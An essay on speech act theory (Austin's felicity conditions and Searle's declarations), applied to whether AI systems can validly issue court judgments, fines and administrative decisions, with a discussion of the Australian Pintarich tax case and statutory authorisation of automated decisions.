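# Should AI systems be allowed to issue binding declarations such as court judgments and payments?

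## How saying something can change a legal or social status

A journalist who writes "the defendant did it" makes a claim about the past. If the claim is wrong, the newspaper prints a correction, and the defendant's legal status stays the same. A criminal court that announces "the defendant did it" as its verdict makes the same claim, but it also turns the defendant into a convicted person, whom the state may fine or imprison. The conviction stands until a higher court overturns it, even if the defendant is innocent. Who says the words, and in what proceeding, determines what other people may or must do afterwards.

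Philosophers of language use the term "speech acts" for the things people do in speaking, such as asserting, promising, ordering and sentencing. Much of the field goes back to lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955, and to revisions by his former student John Searle. Lawyers had long distinguished the "operative" clauses of a deed, which transfer the house, from the recitals, which only set out the circumstances of the transfer. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with this observation and nearly adopted the term "operative" himself.

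### Austin's conditions for success

Austin thought philosophers had assumed for too long that a statement can only describe some fact, truly or falsely. His counterexamples look like statements but don't describe anything. A person says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" while smashing a bottle against it, writes "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will, or says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". In the right circumstances, using these words names the ship, makes the bequest or places the bet, rather than reporting that act. Austin called such utterances performatives, and ordinary statements constatives. On this first account, a performative succeeds or fails but is neither true nor false.

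Austin also argued against the idea that the real act takes place inside the speaker and the words merely report it. If promising were an inward act, a cheat could get out of any bet by saying he hadn't meant it. Austin said that accuracy and morality both favour the saying "our word is our bond". This matters for law because it means that words in the right setting can bind people whatever they are privately thinking.

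Saying something changes a legal or social status only under certain conditions. For example, someone who announces a bet after the race is over has not made a bet. Austin listed six of these conditions, now known as felicity conditions.

Austin's first condition is that there must be an accepted conventional procedure, with a certain conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances. A Christian husband in a Christian country who tells his wife "I divorce you" has not divorced her, because his community recognises no such procedure. Similarly, a man challenged to a duel today can ignore the challenge because duelling is no longer accepted. For Austin, acceptance is more than habit, since anyone may in principle reject a procedure, even one they have followed before. New procedures begin when someone tries something and others accept it, as when a footballer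 first picked up the ball and ran.

The particular persons and circumstances must also be appropriate for the procedure. This condition is not met when someone tries to appoint a person to a post that another person already fills, give away something they don't own, or make a horse a consul. In Austin's best example, a passer-by walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle and proclaims "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*". Nobody had chosen him to name the ship, so it has no new name, even if its owners had already picked *Mr. Stalin*.

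The third and fourth conditions are that the participants carry out the procedure correctly and completely. A seller who writes "my house" when he owns two has not carried it out correctly. A bet that nobody takes up is incomplete, and so is a wedding at which the groom says "I will" and the bride says "I will not". People tolerate some sloppiness in ordinary life, but lawyers are stricter.

The last two conditions apply when a procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, or is meant to start them on a course of conduct. The fifth requires participants to really have those thoughts, feelings or intentions, and the sixth requires them to behave accordingly afterward. A juror who votes to acquit a man she believes is guilty fails the fifth, and someone who makes a sincere promise and then breaks it fails the sixth.

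If any of the first four conditions fails, because the procedure doesn't exist, the wrong person invokes it, or the participants carry it out incorrectly or incompletely, the act is a misfire and does not take effect. For example, a couple is not married if the purser conducts the wedding instead of the captain. If the participants meet those conditions but are insincere or later go back on their word, the act is an abuse, which is defective but still takes effect. A dishonest acquittal still frees the defendant.

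A misfire can still have consequences. A bigamist's second wedding does not create a second marriage, but by going through with it he commits bigamy. The six conditions also overlap. One could say that the man with the bottle was the wrong person, that no procedure exists for strangers to name ships, or that he skipped the step of getting himself appointed. Austin thought the choice did not matter in theory, but he noticed that judges with a doubtful case usually prefer to say that a convention exists and the circumstances did not suit it, because then they seem to be applying law instead of making it.

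He deliberately excluded words spoken under duress, by accident, or by actors on a stage. He also set aside the requirement that the audience hear and understand the words, though he noted that writs are formally served to ensure this.

A verdict can meet all six conditions and still be wrong, and this is the failure that most worries people about verdicts. An umpire with full authority, who follows the rules and sincerely believes what he says, can give a batsman out who was not out. His decision is final, so it is not void, but it has still failed in one respect because, as Austin conceded, the whole point of the procedure is in a way to be correct.

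### Why the sharp contrast failed

The mistaken umpire suggests a problem with the theory. If a performative is neither true nor false, it should make no sense to complain that he got the call wrong, yet it does. Warnings raise the same problem. A walker who says "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" when the bull is not about to charge has still given a warning, but the warning is mistaken.

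Ordinary statements can fail in the same ways as performatives. "John's children are all bald", said when John has no children, is more like the sale of a painting that has already burnt than like a falsehood, because both are void when the thing they refer to doesn't exist. Someone who says that the cat is on the mat without believing it is insincere in the same way as someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it. A man who announces that there are fifty people in the next room without having looked is in no position to state it, and his hearers can only take him to be guessing.

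Austin looked for a grammatical feature that would distinguish performatives from statements and found none that worked. "I promise" is explicit, but a judge can also convict by saying "Guilty" or "You did it", and a spectator can shout "Out!" just as an umpire does without dismissing a player. The word "hereby" is a useful sign in formal documents, but it can also introduce a statement, as in "I hereby state that...". Austin did find that a performative always involves the speaker in some way. In speech, the speaker is the person talking. A written text doesn't show who produced it in the same way, so the author of a written performative has to sign it.

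J. L. Austin gave up his division of utterances into statements and performatives because stating is itself something people do, just as warning and betting are. He held that every genuine utterance has both a meaning and an illocutionary force, which is the act the speaker performs in saying it. He then very tentatively proposed five overlapping families of utterances, two of which bear on courts. Verdictives deliver a finding that something is so, based on evidence or reasons, as juries, arbitrators and umpires do. Exercitives use a power to decide that something is to be so, as in appointing, vetoing or passing sentence. Judges do both when they assess damages and award them.

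### Searle's declarations

If all speech is action, a theory of speech must still explain how christening a ship differs from remarking on the weather. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, argued that Austin had classified English verbs instead of acts, and without a consistent principle. For example, Austin defined exercitives as decisions for or against a course of action, or advocacy of one. But a person who appoints you chairman makes you chairman rather than advocating it.

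Searle names twelve ways in which speech acts can differ and bases his own classes mainly on three of them. The first is illocutionary point, the purpose that belongs to an act of that type. The point of an order, for example, is to try to get the hearer to do something. The second is the psychological state the speaker expresses, such as belief or intention. The third is direction of fit, which Searle illustrates with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but the shopper was supposed to make his purchases match his list, while the detective was supposed to record whatever the shopper took. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man had actually bought pork chops, he can correct the mistake by changing the word on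 his list. If the man bought pork chops when he should have bought bacon, changing his list won't correct his mistake.

The detective's list has a words-to-world direction of fit, which Searle writes as a downward arrow. The shopper's has a world-to-words direction, an upward arrow. With *p* for the content of the utterance, S for the speaker, H for the hearer and ∅ for an empty slot, the five classes come out like this:

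| Class | What the speaker does | Direction of fit | State expressed | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives (statements, reports) | Commits herself to something's being the case | Words to world | Belief | ⊢ ↓ B(p) |
| Directives (orders, requests) | Tries to get the hearer to act | World to words | Desire | ! ↑ W(H does A) |
| Commissives (promises, vows) | Commits herself to a future action | World to words | Intention | C ↑ I(S does A) |
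| Expressives (thanks, apologies) | Expresses a feeling about a fact she presupposes | None | Varies | E ∅ (P)(S/H + property) |
| Declarations (appointing, declaring war) | Brings something about by declaring it to be so | Both | None | D ↕ ∅(p) |

The defining feature of a declaration is that, if it succeeds, the world matches its words. If a speaker succeeds in appointing you chairman, then you are chairman. Declarations are often worded like descriptions. Searle unpacks "You're fired," for example, as "I declare: your employment is (hereby) terminated." The two-way arrow means that the speaker ends the job by representing it as over.

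Making something so by declaring it requires an institution outside language, such as a church, a legal system, private property or a state, and the speaker and hearer must occupy particular places in it. Knowing the language is not enough, and neither is power. An armed robber's gun lets him give his victims a real order to raise their hands, but it gives him no position from which to excommunicate or convict them. Searle allows two exceptions. People can define and name things with no institution beyond the language itself, and God can say "Let there be light."

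Searle holds that declarations have no sincerity condition because they express no psychological state, so a person who declares war cannot lie in doing so. Austin, however, counts "I declare war" as insincere when the speaker does not intend to fight. The disagreement has little practical importance, since both agree that the declaration creates a state of war.

The term "declaration" also has a wider use. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, treat every explicit performative as a declaration, so someone who says "I promise to come" makes the promise by declaring that he promises. Unlike promises, the declarations that dissolve companies or convict defendants need a registry or court. Even theorists from rival schools agree on this. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, survey theories that explain speech acts by convention and theories that explain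 them by the speaker's intentions. They find the conventional account weak for asserting and asking, which people can do across borders and cultures. But they report that no defender of intentions thinks one can get married or testify in court just by speaking with the right intention. Those acts require an institutional background and a jurisdiction.

### Verdicts and umpires' calls

A conviction does not fit neatly among declarations, because whether the accused committed the crime is a question of fact, and the court's words do not change what happened. Searle therefore adds a hybrid, the representative declaration, in which a speaker makes a factual claim and gives it official force. He explains that institutions have judges and umpires because the argument over the facts has to end before a prisoner can be freed or jailed, or a batting side can leave the field. If an umpire calls a runner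 out and the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball, whatever happened at the base.

In the notation Dᵣ ↓↕ B(p), the first arrow belongs to statements and the second to declarations. The B marks a sincerity condition, which ordinary declarations lack, so a judge or juror can lie. An umpire's mistaken call, which had no place in Austin's scheme, succeeds as a declaration but fails as a statement. The classification also separates two complaints about a verdict that are easy to confuse. If the court had no power to give the verdict, there never was one, but if the court only got the facts wrong, the verdict stands until someone with authority removes it.

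Laitinen's *Against representations with two directions of fit* rejects the two-way arrow. It points out that when list and basket agree, nothing distinguishes the shopper's list from the detective's. Direction of fit shows only when they disagree, and then it determines which of them ought to change. If the list includes bananas and the basket has none, the shopper should add bananas to the basket, and the detective should cross them off the list. If one list had both directions of fit, both sides ought to change, so bananas would go into the basket and "bananas" would come off the list. The basket would then contain bananas that the list doesn't include. Applying the rule again would restore the original mismatch, and the cycle would never end.

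Laitinen argues that a direction of fit specifies what ought to happen when words and world don't match, even if a mismatch never arises. This is Laitinen's reply to the possible objection that declarations can never mismatch the world, because one that fails was never a declaration. Searle did not raise that objection in a personal communication that Laitinen reports. He said instead that declarations can fail, and that the fault lies sometimes with the words and sometimes with the world. To Laitinen, that sounds like two representations, each with one direction of fit. But in *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle insists that adjourning a meeting is a single act with both directions at once, not an order combined with a statement.

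The objection looks sound about direction of fit, but it affects little else. Laitinen shows that an event can bring about a fact without having a direction of fit, as when Socrates' death made Xanthippe a widow. Declarations can therefore still create the facts they describe. The objection may not even apply to verdicts. Searle writes a single *p* for a verdict's content, but there are arguably two: that the defendant did the deed, and that the defendant is guilty in law from now on. When an innocent person is convicted, only the first is false, and the verdict is clearly what should change.

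### What keeps the institution going

All of this assumes institutions without explaining them. Searle's later work tries to explain them with the idea of a status function, which a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-euro note works as money because people accept it as money. Presidents and professors depend on the same kind of acceptance. The general form is "X counts as Y in context C", and Searle points out that the Y of one step can be the X of the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as a promise, a promise of a certain sort counts as a legal contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married.

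Searle later loosened the formula in two ways. Sometimes there is no prior rule. If a group of friends won't decide anything until Sally arrives, they have made her the boss just by treating her that way. Sometimes there is also no X. A corporation is not a relabelled building or group of people, and most money is only a record of an amount on a bank's disks. Searle claims that in every case a representation with the logical form of a declaration creates the status, whether or not anybody says it aloud, and that further representations of the same form maintain it. For example, introducing the president to Congress as the president helps maintain that status. This is why revolutionaries care about forms of address and want everyone to be called "comrade".

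Status functions exist to create rights, duties, permissions and authorisations, which Searle calls deontic powers. People who recognise these powers have reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. A jailer, for example, holds a prisoner because a court has sentenced him, whether or not the jailer wants to. Even if the prisoner rejects the verdict, it has effect because jailers, employers and other courts go along with it.

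As Laitinen says, it is widely accepted that institutions depend on people's attitudes. The claim that declarations lie behind every institutional fact is newer and easier to dispute, and Searle himself had written in 1995 that nobody makes a touchdown by saying that he is making it. The narrower claim is enough to explain verdicts and appointments, where someone's words change a status because other people accept a procedure that gives that person's words this effect.

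### A registrar and an impostor

Suppose that, in some place, a couple becomes married when an authorised registrar hears both of them consent in front of witnesses and then says, "I declare you married."

A civil marriage follows an accepted procedure, since the country's law provides for it and people treat those who go through it as spouses. The persons and circumstances are right if the registrar holds the office that day and neither partner is already married. The procedure is carried out correctly if she uses the prescribed words and marries the two people in front of her, and it is complete once both have said yes and she has pronounced them married. The couple is married once these four conditions are met. If the groom wants only a residence permit, he fails the fifth condition, sincere intent, and if he leaves within the week, he fails the sixth, behaving as a spouse afterwards.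 Both are abuses of the procedure, but he is still married. The registrar may privately be certain that the marriage is a mistake, but this makes no difference because, in Searle's terms, her declaration expresses no belief. The couple became married because she, as registrar, said so. Tax officials, hospitals and probate courts will then act on the marriage, even though they had no one at the ceremony.

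If a man who has never held the office says the same words at the same ceremony, the act misfires, even if the couple and all the guests believe him. The procedure exists, he says the formula correctly, and both partners consent and mean it, but he lacks the office, so the second condition fails. The couple has, in Austin's phrase, gone "through a form of marriage". The declaration would fail even if the man were honest. Laitinen mentions a priest who has miscounted the date and doesn't realize that his authority ran out the day before. He means every word, but his declaration fails for the same reason.

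This case is a problem for the account based on acceptance. If Sally becomes the boss because her friends treat her as the boss, the couple should become married once everyone treats them as married. The likely answer is that the guests accept the procedure for marrying people, and accept this marriage only because they think a registrar performed it. They will stop accepting it once they learn the truth. If the truth never comes out, the two may live, file taxes and inherit as spouses, and it is not obvious that "X counts as Y in C" settles whether they were married all along. A lawyer who knew the facts would say that everyone had been mistaken. Legislators could also pass a rule validating weddings held in good faith before an impostor, and that rule, rather than the impostor's words, would then make the couple married.

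If an AI system says the same words without error, can it hold the office of registrar, and should anyone appoint it?

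## Whether a machine can perform a declaration

A declaration succeeds only if the speaker has the authority to make it. Most people who declare war on France, for example, change nothing, because they are not heads of state. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) use this example in their paper *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, where they consider which of the five classes of speech act suit conversational agents, programs that talk with people in ordinary language. They argue that these agents should avoid declarations, which they call performatives, "in most contexts", because a chatbot usually lacks the necessary authority.

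Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's doubts about other classes of speech act have a different source. A chatbot that outputs "I'm so angry right now" expresses a feeling it may be unable to have. One that promises to help with a broken bicycle may not understand the commitment or be able to keep it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise neither difficulty about declarations, where the chatbot is in the same position as a private citizen or Austin's man with the bottle because nobody has given it the office.

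But an institution can appoint a private citizen to an office, and then the citizen's words take effect. Suppose a legislature provides that a couple becomes married when a designated system has recorded both consents and displays the words "I declare you married". The objection that the system lacks authority would not apply. It is less clear whether the legislature can appoint a machine at all. Austin's examples of failed appointments include a horse made consul. A decree would hardly have helped, because a horse can't propose a motion or give an order. Software can produce the words of any order or judgment, so anyone who thinks its appointment would also fail has to name some other incapacity.

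### One refusal, three questions

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a mortgage applicant called Lucie, whose bank turns her down within minutes. A neural network called SmartCredit, trained on millions of old cases scored by human assessors, gives her a credit score of 550. Another part of the system then refuses the loan, and no human is directly involved. Cappelen and Dever find it natural to say that one part of the system "says" her score is low and another "decides" against her.

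The score is a claim about Lucie and may be mistaken, while the refusal is a declaration that ends her application whether or not she would have repaid the loan. The refusal raises three questions: whether it took effect, whose refusal it was, and who must answer to Lucie if the score was wrong. These questions can have different answers even when no software is involved. If a new loan officer misreads a file and turns a customer down, the refusal takes effect and it is the bank's refusal. The bank owes the customer an apology, and the officer has to explain himself to the bank.

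Something can take legal effect without anyone acting, as when a lease runs out at midnight. A rule can attach a legal effect to an event, and an AI system's output is at least an event. So even if software can't perform speech acts, its outputs could still be legally binding.

### The charge of simulation

A common objection is that an AI system can write a perfect judgment but cannot issue one. On this view, its output has no more legal force than a sentence pronounced by an actor in a courtroom drama, because the system holds no office, its words are not part of a legal procedure, and it does not share in the collective intention by which people treat a court's words as binding.

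AI systems currently lack an office and a procedure for issuing declarations, but legislators could create both. A court could register a system's output, serve it on the parties and hear appeals against it. Collective intention looks harder to supply, but the community needs it more than the officer does. A registrar's declaration works because other people accept the procedure, whatever she privately thinks of it. Software could therefore take her place without sharing that acceptance, provided other people accepted the new procedure. If they rejected it, the declaration would fail because of their attitudes, not because of anything the software lacked.

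Another version of the objection concerns reasoning. In *Simulated Reasoning and the Crisis of Legal Liability*, Kildeev uses "simulated reasoning" to mean producing structures that resemble reasoning without anyone doing the reasoning. Kildeev argues that both Anglo-American and continental theories of legal responsibility presuppose a thinking subject, and that this assumption becomes unstable once legal practice relies on systems that don't think. This is a serious problem for determining who is responsible for a decision, but the decision can take effect before anyone has resolved it.

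Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether a machine's output could do everything a judge's ruling does and still not be law in the full sense. People count a successful operation as surgery whether a person or a robot performed it, and Avery thinks they see algorithmic trading the same way. Law may be different if its authority depends on people giving reasons to one another. Avery imagines a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. An AI system processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns the correct result, but no person has listened to her or taken responsibility for the reasons. The essay leaves the question open, since it may also be that signatures, votes and publicly stated reasons are enough to make a ruling law, whoever wrote the first draft.

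The woman has lost something, but that alone doesn't make the judgment void. If a human magistrate had ignored everything she said, she would have good grounds for an appeal, but she would still owe the fine until she won. Avery ties legitimacy to the trust that leads people to comply with legal authorities, but a judgment can bind people who distrust it. Distrust could still matter in the long run, because if almost everyone stops accepting a court, it will eventually no longer be one.

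The simulation objection is also hard to reconcile with Searle's claim that ordinary declarations have no sincerity condition. If it makes no difference what a registrar believes about a marriage, it should make no difference if she has no beliefs about it. The same goes for adjourning a meeting or ordering a payment. However, a declaration with no sincerity condition may still need an intention. A registrar who mutters the formula in her sleep does not marry the couple, because she does not mean to perform the ceremony. A critic can reply that software never means to do anything.

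### Texts that nobody meant

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, answer this critic for legal texts such as statutes. They agree that language models have no intentions but deny that making law requires any.

Rabanos and Spaić argue against the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, among others, who held that an authority makes law only by an act that expresses its intention to make that very law. They reply that a legislator may have several intentions: to produce a rulebook of some kind (type intention), to produce one with this particular content (token intention), or to change how people behave (causal intention). A legislator can have some of these without the others. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire act that the 35-member council had adopted. He had used a 49-word prompt and kept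 quiet about the text's origin because he thought the council would otherwise not have voted on it. In cases like this, the person who writes the prompt intends to make law and to change behaviour, but no one has a token intention behind the wording. Rabanos and Spaić also consider a system that makes laws without any human prompt. All three intentions are then missing, so on the traditional view none of its output could be law.

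They prefer to give up the requirement, drawing on three lines of thought. Some theorists of artefacts hold that an object's function can come from how people use it, whatever its maker intended. The legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona held that statutes are imperatives without a commander. In his view, they guide people because someone followed certain formalities and attached the label "law", and the will of the legislator is a fiction. Francesca Poggi allows that legislators share an intention to take part in a procedure and accept its result as law, but she finds no shared intention about what the text means. In her view, readers simply assume one.

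Rabanos and Spaić think the output of a language model can count as law if people use it as law. They end with a thought experiment in which a tribe without formal rules finds a book of prescriptive sentences and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chieftain settles disputes from the book, and children learn from it how to behave. Then a member of the tribe discovers a thousand cats jumping on typewriters in the woods, and a person who copies out whatever happens to make sense and binds it into books. The tribe member runs home shouting that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, because the tribe uses the book as law.

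He does seem to be wrong, but that is because the tribe held a meeting and made the cats' words law by an ordinary human declaration. The council in Porto Alegre did the same when it voted. Poggi's theory still requires an intention at this step, from the people who take part in the procedure. The thought experiment is good evidence that the words of a binding text can come from something that means nothing by them, but much weaker evidence that a machine can enact them.

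The unprompted system is a harder case because nobody votes on what it produces. The community would have to accept a general rule in advance, such as "whatever the system enters in this register is law". The formula "X counts as Y in context C" does not require X to be a human utterance. One could describe each entry as a declaration by the machine, or say that the community made a single declaration when it adopted the rule and that the machine only determines what follows from it, as a lottery drum determines who wins. People's rights and duties would be the same under either description.

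This also helps explain why the sleeping registrar's words fail. The procedure requires an officer who is awake and in earnest, which separates weddings from rehearsals and accidents. An institution could separate a system's real outputs from its test runs in another way, such as by giving effect only to entries in an official register. It could also require a mind. Rabanos and Spaić accept that a legal system may count only what an intentional agent produces, and in *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian tax case, a majority of the judges held that a "decision" requires a mental process. But that requirement belongs to a particular body of law, and a legislature can change it.

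### Verdicts and the missing belief

On Searle's account, verdicts differ from statutes because they also express a belief about what happened. A judge's verdict takes effect even if the judge is lying, but a lying judge is still capable of believing what the verdict says. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report that many accounts of assertion require this capacity and an intention to speak. For example, ants that happen to trace a true sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand have not asserted anything.

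Suppose a traffic system that cannot hold beliefs issues a speeding fine. Its finding that the driver was speeding would be neither sincere nor a lie. A statute could still make the driver owe the money, so the declaration would take effect. But the system would not have claimed that the driver was speeding, so that claim would have to come from someone else.

The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think a speaker can assert something only if it can be sanctioned, which requires that other people keep track of its credibility, that it is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for it. They think people can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape them during training. But they argue that chatbots have no interests, so losing credibility can't be bad for them. They compare chatbots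 to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is warm.

The objection that a machine has nothing to lose has little force against ordinary declarations. An umpire whose reputation is ruined can still give batsmen out until someone replaces him, because his power comes from his office. The objection has more force against the factual part of a verdict, because an umpire's account of what happened is more believable when he has something to lose by getting it wrong.

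Williams and Bayne reply that the capacities behind assertion come in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something close to asserting, though she may not fully understand the word or the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots are capable of it too. As part of their evidence, they cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. By altering that activity, Marks and Tegmark could make the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. The models therefore seem to have internal states that function in some ways like beliefs.

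The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, and appointing is one of their examples. They are surely right about declarations, since a couple is either married or not, and a court can't partly convict someone. But a verdict combines a claim with a declaration, and only the declaration has to be all or nothing. A traffic system might come fairly close to asserting that a driver was speeding, while the fine it issues is fully in force under the law.

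### Speaking through the system

When an AI system says that a driver was speeding, the claim may be someone else's. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that people or companies are responsible for what machines say, if anyone is. He gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop to ask for a bag of flour. The request is his, even though she says the words. Green and Michel apply the same idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. They argue that the department fines the driver because it implicitly endorses the system's outputs.

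Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such principal, because no person chose or approved its particular sentences. This objection limits the theory as an account of chatbot conversation, but it matters much less for declarations. Declarations like those made by courts and police departments require an institutional position, and whoever holds that position is the obvious principal.

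They also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, and an advanced chatbot seems to be more than that. A spokesman who chooses his own words is more than a conduit, but he makes his own assertions about what his principal thinks, so he needs the understanding and beliefs that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ordinary declarations largely escape this dilemma too. Suppose a club lets its secretary admit anyone she considers suitable. When she admits an applicant, he becomes a member even if nobody else in the club has heard of him. The club has given her its power to admit members without any belief passing between them. If the club gave the same power to software, the club itself would still be admitting the new member.

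The speeding fine is more difficult. The police department has endorsed the system's outputs in general, but it may have no belief about this driver and may not hear of him until he complains. The department could reply that institutions often announce findings that no single person holds in full, as when a panel of judges decides by majority. But those judges have at least considered the case. The theory of a principal explains well whose fine it is, but it doesn't identify anyone who believes that the driver was speeding. An official could form that belief by examining the evidence before signing, though a signature without an examination would add nothing.

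### Someone to answer for it

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that people who shop through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, are buying from Amazon and not from Alexa. If a customer orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr thinks this theory fails for systems that go on learning after the sale. In an imagined case, the owner of an "Alexa 2.0" tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect. The product works as advertised, but it is still learning, and the company can't tell why it failed this time.

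Löhr holds that assertions and promises create duties to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn, you are the one who can complain when I don't. The man with the cold dinner wants someone who owes him an answer in this way, but neither the company nor the device seems to be the right one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. We can either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, and Löhr prefers to extend it.

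That a system is still learning is a poor excuse for a police department to give a driver who never agreed to help train it, though it may persuade a customer who bought the system on those terms. The department also can't collect the money and then attribute the fine to the machine when the driver asks for a reason. Löhr also accepts that a new law can fill a responsibility gap. Legislators could make the department liable for every fine its system issues, so that the driver would know whom to sue.

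Even under such a law, if nobody can find out why the system decided that the driver was speeding, the department can cancel the fine and refund him, but it can't tell him why he was fined.

A 2023 Massachusetts bill to regulate AI models tried to assign this kind of responsibility. Rabanos and Spaić report that state senator Barry Finegold drafted it with ChatGPT's help. One clause attributes any errors in the text to the human authors, not to the language model.

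## How law gives an automated output the force of an official decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on an official letter whose contents no official had decided, though people who receive such letters usually assume that one has. The case shows what can go wrong when an agency uses software to send its decisions and no statute determines whose decisions they are.

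### A tax letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could act in the name of the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation.

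The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for the arrangement in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano then typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of computer templates. The system generated and sent a letter, which he never read. The office agreed in the letter, which carried the Deputy Commissioner's name, to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described the sum as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest had got there. The lump sum was about $17,000 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the whole debt. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's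 bank lent him the money, and he paid on the last day.

The office kept charging him interest, and by May 2015 it wanted another $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to waive part of the interest, partly because of its own mistaken letter. Pintarich went to court, arguing that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest and couldn't use it again on worse terms.

He lost at trial and lost his appeal two to one. All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had not decided on the waiver that the letter expressed, and he believed that he wasn't allowed to waive more than $75,000. So there had been no decision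 in December 2014, and the office was free to make one later.

In Austin's terms the waiver misfired, even though Celantano had the legal power to waive the whole amount. The $75,000 limit, which he took to be binding, was only an internal policy. The majority in effect treated the letter like the marriage formula muttered by a registrar in her sleep.

They took their two requirements from a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The judge held that a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an act that makes it final. The dispute was about whether the member could still change his conclusion, since nobody doubted that he had reached one.

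Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, accepted this as a fair account of how people usually make decisions but not as a test of whether they have made one. He cited a case about beach polo, in which a council had granted one organiser a permit for a beach on a particular day. The court held that by granting it, the council had also refused a rival's application for the same beach and day, even without considering the refusal. The majority replied that the facts of that case were unusual.

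Kerr would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher fails this test, and the recipient can ignore it. Celantano's letter passes because he was doing his job and had authority to do it. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it for mistakes. A court order is still a decision even when it fails to express what the judge intended, and judges have a separate procedure for correcting such slips. Kerr also found it artificial that the office treated the letter's payment arrangement as its decision but denied that the part about interest was one.

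Kerr's view seems better for people who have to rely on official letters, since they can't rely much on a letter if the official can avoid being bound by testifying that he didn't mean it. The majority conceded that the result might look unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts that they will be, given how much correspondence agencies now generate by computer. The appeal judges raised two other arguments that might have helped Pintarich, that the letter had led to a contract and that estoppel applied. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. But he had not used either argument at trial, and the court refused to let him add them. In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

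The majority's rule can also help the citizen, because a tax demand that no official had considered might not be a decision either, and the recipient might not owe the money. But much of administrative law is about challenging decisions, so a demand that isn't legally a decision may be hard to challenge. Huggins worries that courts will therefore be unable to review some errors.

If a decision requires a mental process, software can't make one unless a statute provides otherwise. Many Australian statutes do. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers make decisions for the responsible officer. Kerr mentions one such provision in the law on registering business names. No such provision featured in Pintarich's case.

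### The parts of an authorising provision

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the federal government's bills. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated in March, explains what an agency must settle before it asks for a provision on automated decisions. It is introductory guidance for agencies rather than a statement of the law, but it covers the parts that such a provision needs. They are easiest to follow in an example. Suppose a statute entitles people to register a boat if it is under twelve metres long, has a current safety certificate and belongs to someone who has paid the fee. Parliament might then add:

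1. The Registrar may arrange for a computer program to decide applications to register boats.
2. A decision made by the program is taken to be a decision of the Registrar.
3. The Registrar may substitute another decision for one made by the program.
4. An applicant may ask the tribunal to review a decision under this section.

The first subsection gives the express authority that OPC requires whenever a system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. OPC's definition of automated decision-making also covers systems that recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data for an official, but the requirement applies to systems that make the decision themselves. In Austin's terms, the subsection creates a procedure that includes the program. If the program registers her boat, the applicant doesn't have to show that a person considered her application.

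The first subsection also limits the program to applications to register boats. If the program cancelled an existing registration, the cancellation would have no more authority than the stranger's naming of the ship. A statute that instead let the program take "any action under this Act" would give it every power that Parliament had given the Registrar, including some that Parliament may not have had in mind.

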